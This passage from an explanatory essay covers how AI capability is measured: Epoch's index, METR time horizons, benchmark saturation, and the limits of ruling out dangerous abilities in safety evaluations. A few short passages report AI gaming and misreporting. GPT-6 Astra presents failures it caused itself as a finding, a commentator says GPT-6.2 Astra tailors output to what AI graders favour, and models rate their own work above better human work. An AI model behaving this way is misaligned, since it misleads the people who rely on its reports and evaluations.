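| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| Newer | | 60% |

If both tests have a slope of 1, a model's capability minus a test's difficulty equals the log-odds of its score. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Set the older model's capability to 0. It scored 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 0.
2. The middle model's 90% on the easy test has log-odds of 2.2, so its capability is 2.2.
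3. Its 20% on the hard test has log-odds of −1.4, so the hard test's difficulty is 2.2 + 1.4 = 3.6.
4. The newer model's 60% on the hard test has log-odds of 0.4, so its capability is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0.

The newer model is 4.0 units ahead of the older one, although the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score about 98% on the easy test and the older model 3% on the hard one. Running those tests would check these predictions.

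Four scores aren't enough to work out the slopes as well, but a second model that took both tests would provide enough data. If it scored 80% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, it would be 0.8 behind the middle model in log-odds on both, so the slopes would be equal. If it scored 80% on the easy test but 5% on the hard one, it would be 1.6 behind on the hard test. The hard test's slope would then be about 1.9, and the newer model's capability would be 3.1 instead of 4.0.

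The method therefore works only if at least one model has been run on both tests. Otherwise, we could not compare the newer model with the older one.

The linking scores also have to be well below 100%. If the middle model had scored 99.5% on the easy test, its capability would be 5.3, and at 99.9% it would be 6.9. On a test with 1,000 questions, those two scores differ by four answers, which a few wrong labels could explain. The error would also shift the estimates for the hard test and the newer model by the same 1.6 units.

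The scale has the same weakness at the top. If the newest model gets full marks on every test, we can't put an upper limit on its capability, just as we can't estimate an upper limit on a player's Elo rating from wins alone. Ranking that model against an even better one requires a harder test.

### What the units mean

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so a model rated 4.0 is not twice as capable as one rated 2.0. The size of a unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged.

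Differences between ratings have a limited meaning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A gain of that size raises a model's score from 50% to 65% on a test with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 95% on a test with a slope of 5. The gain doesn't measure how much more useful the model has become. Rating steps that are equal under the chosen S-curve would also not be equal under a different one.

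A single rating also hides differences in models' strengths. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But when people graded the work against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard on any task.

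Part of that difference may arise because the tasks are much narrower than the index. Ho and colleagues had already acknowledged that describing a model by one number is an oversimplification, that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work, and that developers can optimise models for particular tests. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't remove these problems.

### Hours of human work

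METR measures AI progress in a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. The tasks take humans from a few seconds to more than 20 hours, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR estimates a time horizon in three steps:

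1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
2. A model attempts every task several times, about eight according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
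3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task of length t, β is the slope for that model, and h is its 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is 50%.

This is item response theory, with the logarithm of h as capability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. The one change is that a task's difficulty comes from how long people take to do it, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores.

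Other probabilities follow from the same curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates are about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

In the original paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the figure is about a tenth.

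METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It is not the time the model spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours in the first version. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

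The human times come from people who are new to the task. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel.

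### Running short of long tasks

A time horizon can grow without limit, but METR can measure it only with tasks of about the right length. If a model passes nearly every task up to 20 hours, there is little evidence about where its success rate falls to 50%. These are METR's estimates for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Version | 50% horizon | Interval | Top ÷ bottom |
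|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.9 hours | 0.5–1.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2.3 hours | 1.1–4.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21.1 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | 16 hours or more | 8.5–55 | 6.5 |

The tasks in the original suite mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), and only 14 of the 170 took eight hours or longer. This was enough to measure the best model in March 2025, which had a time horizon of under an hour.

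METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose to 31. These changes considerably narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon, but only five of the 31 long tasks had a measured human completion time.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, though METR reused old results for the oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Part of the faster growth therefore came from the choice of tasks.

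The improvement in precision didn't last. In February, three weeks after the new version, METR released an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. Opus 4.6 came close to 15 hours within weeks. But she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses.

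In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's interval overlaps almost completely with that of Opus 4.6. The overlap overstates the doubt about which model is better, because both attempted the same tasks and much of each interval reflects the choice of tasks. But the suite could no longer measure how much better the newer model was.

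### How much depends on the fit?

When few tasks are long enough, the estimated horizon depends more on the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's Alexander Barry then checked other choices in the analysis. In one test, he changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

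Careless mistakes on easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured horizon. The usual curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so if a model fails a few of them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve to make those failures less improbable. A flatter curve also falls more slowly at long task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

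Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single slope for all models and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours.

The task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. When Barry tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 25 to 40%, but he considered the correction very uncertain.

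Another objection is that too few tasks determine a result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original suite. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained a model for them, even by accident.

METR can partly test this by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. For most models, the 50% horizon then changes by 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine learning research tasks on which the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this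 kind of work, though even then its measured horizon depends heavily on a few tasks.

His overall reply to the criticism is that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside METR's published intervals. He regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and the intervals already include it. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it also means the single numbers on METR's chart deserve much less attention than they usually get. Most of the changes he tried also lower the recent 50% horizons.

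### Equal multiples, unequal steps

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These are equal gains in ability only if each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Barry acknowledged that human time is a very imperfect proxy for difficulty and that he had not modelled the two separately.

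Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did it in October. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler version replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is the model's ability and b is a slope that all models share. The function f can rise quickly or slowly, but never fall. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, since two tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for a model. It also allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts.

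The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In that flat range, a task that takes a person 15 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 4 minutes, so a small improvement in ability can produce a large jump in the time horizon.

Suppose difficulty rises by 1 unit between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 5 units between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. If models improve by 5 units a year, their time horizon will grow from 3 to 30 minutes in about ten weeks, then take a year to reach 5 hours. A chart of time horizons would show progress slowing sharply, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

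Nguyen and Fithian tested their fits on groups of tasks they had left out. Both versions predicted success better than a shared-slope version of METR's curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. The reanalysis therefore changes the early part of METR's chart much more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

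Other work supports a strong overall relationship between human time and difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulties from model results and found that a straight line against the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's tasks. There could still be a flat stretch, because a line can fit well from seconds to many hours and be wrong over part of that range.

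Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published time horizons track their estimates of general ability almost exactly, and more closely than they track their estimates of time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' general ability, even where the times it gives in minutes and hours are inaccurate. That would make it more like the Epoch Capabilities Index than it appears.

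In other kinds of work, human time may also hardly predict whether models succeed, as METR found when it tried the method on questions about videos. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the horizon a useful summary for mathematical programming puzzles, but it depends on the human baseline and the type of task. METR found exponential growth in several other fields, with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

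Nobody knows how task difficulty rises with human time beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest task in version 1.1. The curve might flatten again, which would make a 300-hour horizon only slightly more impressive than a 30-hour one, or it might become steeper. A straight-line fit would not show either change, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with each new set of long tasks.

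### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

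According to the update, some abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The original paper's figure for 2019 to 2025 was seven months.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

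Performance on the design task is nevertheless improving. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", though a design may clear the bar and still not be good enough to use. A scale with a few verbal grades can't show whether progress is exponential, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

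Training may explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Developers reward models for successful attempts, which is easiest in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks therefore measures models on the kind of work where training has been most effective.

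Real work seems to lie somewhere in between. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is an attempt to quantify the difference. People had begun to extrapolate METR's horizons to newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, these extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

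These ratios combine two separate problems. The internal tasks are messier than METR's, and METR had found from the beginning that models do worse on messy tasks. The horizons are also extrapolated rather than measured, on the assumption that the old relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds for models far too capable for the old suite. The comparison is a good reason not to read an extrapolated horizon as the length of an ordinary job, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements on its own tasks were wrong.

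### The supply of unsolved tasks

Neither scale has a maximum, but both need tasks that the best models still fail some of the time, and the supply of those is finite. For METR, adding such tasks becomes more expensive as models improve. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, in two years. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task, so timing a single task of that length would take more than a year of paid work, even if all four succeeded.

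Expert estimates are cheaper, but by Barry's figures about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. *BRIDGE* offers another way to avoid the cost of timing people, by estimating how long a task would take a person from how often models pass it. This can fill in missing times for existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. But when every model fails a task, or every model passes it, the results show only that the task is hard or easy, not how long it would take a person. For tasks longer than any with a known human time, the method also assumes that the straight line continues.

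Epoch AI can extend its index more easily, because it can add any new benchmark that enough models have taken. But the benchmark still has to include tasks that the leading models can't reliably do. FrontierMath Erdős would help for now, since even GPT-6 Astra failed most of its problems and a computer can check every proof. Models also can't yet design a useful test of AI, but METR's researchers have to judge each attempt at that task themselves.

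## When a curve flattens, has progress slowed?

A flat score curve can mean that the test has little room left for improvement, that the systems have stopped improving at the task, or that faults in the test are keeping scores lower than they should be. People often choose an explanation from the shape of the curve alone, as Sarah Constantin did with ImageNet before she replotted the data. All three can produce the same shape, but a few checks can often tell them apart.

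Suppose the leading models have scored about 84% on a test of 1,000 questions for a year. Experts could answer the 160 questions that the best model got wrong, without seeing the answer key or the model's answers. If they give the same answer as the model on 120 of them, the key is probably wrong on those questions, and a model that answered everything correctly would score only about 88%. If their answers match the key and they find the questions easy, the models still can't do something that people can. If the experts disagree with one another, the questions may have no single right answer.

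This audit doesn't show whether the models kept improving during that year. To find out, someone has to test last year's best model and this year's on harder questions about the same subject. If last year's model gets 20% and this year's gets 45%, the models improved even though scores on the old test didn't. If both get 20%, progress has probably stalled. If both get zero, the new test is too hard to show whether the models improved.

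More than one explanation for a flattened curve can be right. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests had lowered the apparent maximum score to about 84%, and the best model was already within three points of it.

### The flat year of 2022

In 2023, scores on most of the 50 or so benchmarks tracked for the AI Index, Stanford's annual review of the field, had hardly changed in a year. Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, told Stanford HAI that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made" on these tests. She wanted broader ones, such as Stanford's HELM, which also scores fairness and efficiency. The published report left out some of the flat benchmarks, so readers probably saw less of the flattening than the Index team did.

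Parli's reading fits ImageNet, where most of the remaining error came from the labels. It is less certain for the Visual Question Answering Challenge, where the best model still had room to improve.

Language models improved a great deal in the same year. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best listed model from the end of 2021 has a rating of 109, and the best from 2022 has 119. For comparison, GPT-4 has 126 and GPT-5 has 150. The early ratings are rough and their confidence intervals overlap, but they show no sign of a general stall. GPT-4 came out three weeks before the AI Index report. In the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, recalls that models of about that time could suddenly do many of the easier question-answering tasks, and test makers had to find harder ones.

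The capabilities index was also nearly flat for a year. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023, and by the end of February 2024 the best rating was less than one point higher. The record then rose another 27 points by November 2025. No ceiling limited the ratings during the flat year, so an observer at the time could reasonably have concluded from them that AI was stuck. Even the flatness is uncertain, because the interval around GPT-4's rating is 18 points wide.

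### Plateaus near zero

Scores can also look stuck near the bottom of a scale. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. At launch in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The HRD trade-press article *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported in mid-2026 that the figure was still below 5% and had barely moved. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

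A rise from 2.5% to 5% would double the number of accepted projects, though it would hardly show on a chart that runs to 100%. The agent software was also better for the July results, so the jump may not be due entirely to the models.

Epoch AI found that practice didn't help models at a board game, but results from newer models soon overturned that finding. A plateau well below the maximum score is evidence about the models and methods of the time, and in 2026 such evidence has gone out of date within months.

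### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It dates this 90% acceleration to April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

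The dates match only roughly. OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's earliest reasoning model in Epoch AI's table, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. The estimated date and size of the change also depend partly on some very uncertain ratings, because the change comes right after the flat year.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration could have come from a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are likely to be strongest. An index that includes many tests of one skill increasingly measures that skill, so models good at it rise relative to others. The newer benchmarks are also more sensitive to differences between models. In Epoch AI's fit, their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep, on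 average, as those of older benchmarks.

METR's task suite has a similar shift in task type. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single short actions, and most of the rest are jobs with many steps. A small gain in reliability per step becomes a large gain over a whole job, so steady improvement would look faster once models had finished the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. METR's scores do start to climb faster at about that point. Shifts in the tests may therefore explain both accelerations, in which case neither confirms the other.

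The essay calls this case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might be sharper, and the fitting procedure allows for differences in slope. WeirdML, which stayed the same throughout, shows no acceleration. That fits the essay's explanation, but it is only one test. A better check would run models from 2022 to 2025 on one fixed set of tasks, chosen without regard to what any of the models could do.

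### How new tests can exaggerate progress

Test makers choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass can't rank them. Part of the later rise in scores comes from choosing tasks this way.

Suppose the best model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and a test maker builds a new benchmark from the 40 it failed. That model scores 0% on the new benchmark. The next model also passes 60 of the 100 tasks, 50 that the first model passed and 10 that it failed. The top score on the new benchmark rises from 0% to 25%, although the new model is no better overall. On the 60 tasks left out, the score falls from 100% to 83%, but few people still run a saturated test.

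This effect can explain an early rise but not a nearly perfect score. To pass all 40 new tasks without any overall gain, a model would have to lose two-thirds of its old abilities. In practice, models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, had become much better at that kind of mathematics.

A series of solved tests can still overstate progress outside the subjects tested, because test makers write many tests of mathematics and code, which software can easily grade. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits Epoch AI's index by subject. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and scores a record 170 in mathematics, but trails by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Adding more hard mathematics tests to the index would probably widen Astra's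 overall lead even if neither model changed.

Tests that imitate paid work are broader, but their makers also need tasks they can grade. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these tests, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

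### Is there a right vertical axis?

Saying that progress has slowed requires a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, just as each degree Celsius is an equal amount of warming. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has such a scale for AI. A student who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a math test is probably better at math than one who answers four, but it makes no sense to call her 50% better. Benchmark scores likewise rank models without measuring how much better one is than another.

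Which reductions in error rate matter also depends on the job. Almost all of an autopilot's value comes from removing the last few errors, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough in one attempt out of a hundred would already be extremely valuable.

Time horizons don't avoid the problem, even though hours are real units. On METR's task suite, each 6-percentage-point increase in score goes with about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and a steep exponential when plotted as hours. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The essay proposes that the curve is exponential because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them.

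One reply is that many questions can be answered by ranking models, without measuring the gaps between them. If no new model beats the old record on a test with plenty of room for improvement, progress on that test has stopped, however the axis is scaled. Rescaling the axis also doesn't change the date on which one developer's models overtook another's, or whether a developer is a year behind. But judging whether progress has slowed or sped up requires an axis on which equal distances represent equal progress.

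Epoch AI answers that harder question by treating its index as linear in capability, so that a bend in the trend means a real change of pace. The essay objects that the spacing between ratings comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. It concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and that even replacing the ratings with ranks changes little, since the two correlate at about 0.97. But a chart can look much the same after such a change and still have the wrong spacing. Ranks, for example, can't measure pace, because a developer who releases a hundred small upgrades climbs many more ranks than one who saves them up for a single release, even if both end with the same model.

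Better theory might eventually provide a common scale for measuring AI progress. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists took a long time to develop a temperature scale that depends on neither. According to the essay, something similar may be possible for AI but will probably be harder, because the existing measures disagree much more than the liquids did. For now, the essay describes economic results, such as what customers will pay, as the least bad summary. They measure something people care about, though prices and employment also depend on much besides what the models can do.

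### Six models at Epoch AI's own work

A fixed standard that matters to someone avoids part of this difficulty, because we can count how often models meet it. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried this with his own tasks, and the agents available then failed all of them.

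Epoch AI then expanded the trial. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five kinds of task from the organisation's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models must gather context and use tools as employees do. Graders check the output against a list of requirements that an employee's work must meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

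Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly tied on the capabilities index but scored 82% and 65% respectively in the November round, which Hong reported. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to leave the grading to models.

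Models that average 82% may be meeting the easier requirements, so more than a fifth of the work may remain. In an October pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who missed that mistake would have published a false result, however good the rest of the report was.

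The finding that no model passed any task also partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues explain that they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Like benchmark makers, they dropped a solved task, so a reader who saw only the remaining tasks would miss a case in which AI had taken over some of the work.

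The gap of 17 points is harder to dismiss. With so few kinds of task, one very poor result can move the average a lot, but a real difference would have a plausible explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. These are one commentator's impressions, but such weaknesses would hurt a model's performance more in work for an employer than in an exam.

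### Showing what a model cannot do

Saturation is a bigger problem when a safety decision depends on the test. AI developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain dangerous things. If a model fails a test even after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, that supports the claim. But a pass shows only that the model can do at least that much, so once it passes every test, the testers have no upper bound on its abilities.

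Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One threshold for the ASL-4 level of its safety policy is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had used tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated them. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model had crossed the threshold, and they said no.

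METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could not set an upper bound from the results, so it relied on weaker evidence: the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, it made poor choices on an open-ended research task, and a small amount of information from Anthropic suggested that its abilities were on trend. METR judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

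Harder tests would restore the bound for a while, but they would be increasingly expensive. In April a METR researcher, giving a personal view, estimated the work needed to time people on 50 new 32-hour tasks. With two people per task, it would take at least 3,200 hours of expert work, almost two years for one full-time worker, and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has typically collected four attempts per task, which would double the hours. Writing the tasks would cost extra, and models might solve them before they were ready. The researcher expected that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

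Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski are less pessimistic in the Epoch AI podcast. Adamczewski expects people to pay more for tests as the answers become more important, and guesses that AI already lets him build them twice as fast. Burnham points out that GPQA, which was expensive to write, remained useful after reasoning models arrived.

Adamczewski can make his own benchmark, MirrorCode, harder by choosing larger programs. A model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. Before he released it, models had rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an engineer weeks. The hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines, were still unsolved. Burnham thinks even a test that is saturated on release is useful, because it shows how far models have come. But such a test doesn't help anyone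 who needs evidence that a model is not dangerous.

### What could replace the missing bound?

Uplift studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't. They measure a real effect, such as whether AI helps someone get further towards making a biological weapon, but one study of that question took months, and developers may have a stronger model by the time such a study ends. METR's earlier method of measuring uplift among programmers has also become less reliable, and METR has been considering surveys instead. In one survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Such figures describe how much AI helps today's users, and a model's dangerous abilities could go well beyond the help those users get.

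Unsolved mathematical problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős, are free of leaked answers only until someone publishes a solution. A model's failure to solve them is also poor evidence that it is safe, because a model that can't solve a problem mathematicians have been stuck on for decades might still be able to automate ordinary research or break into a computer network.

Experts can assess work that no program can grade. But outside forecasters may know too little about the newest models, and others have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. The 16 researchers at Anthropic were well placed to judge Opus 4.6, but their employer had an interest in the answer.

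Outside auditors with access to a company's internal information could have both inside knowledge and some independence, and they could also use the other three methods. Audits are therefore the most promising of the four, but such arrangements are at an early stage. Auditors would need enough time and access to reach a firm conclusion, which METR lacked with Mythos 5, and the public would have to trust them. Even a good audit can give a reassuring bound only while the model lacks the dangerous ability. As the METR researcher points out, if AI keeps improving, an accurate measurement will eventually show that a model has a dangerous ability.
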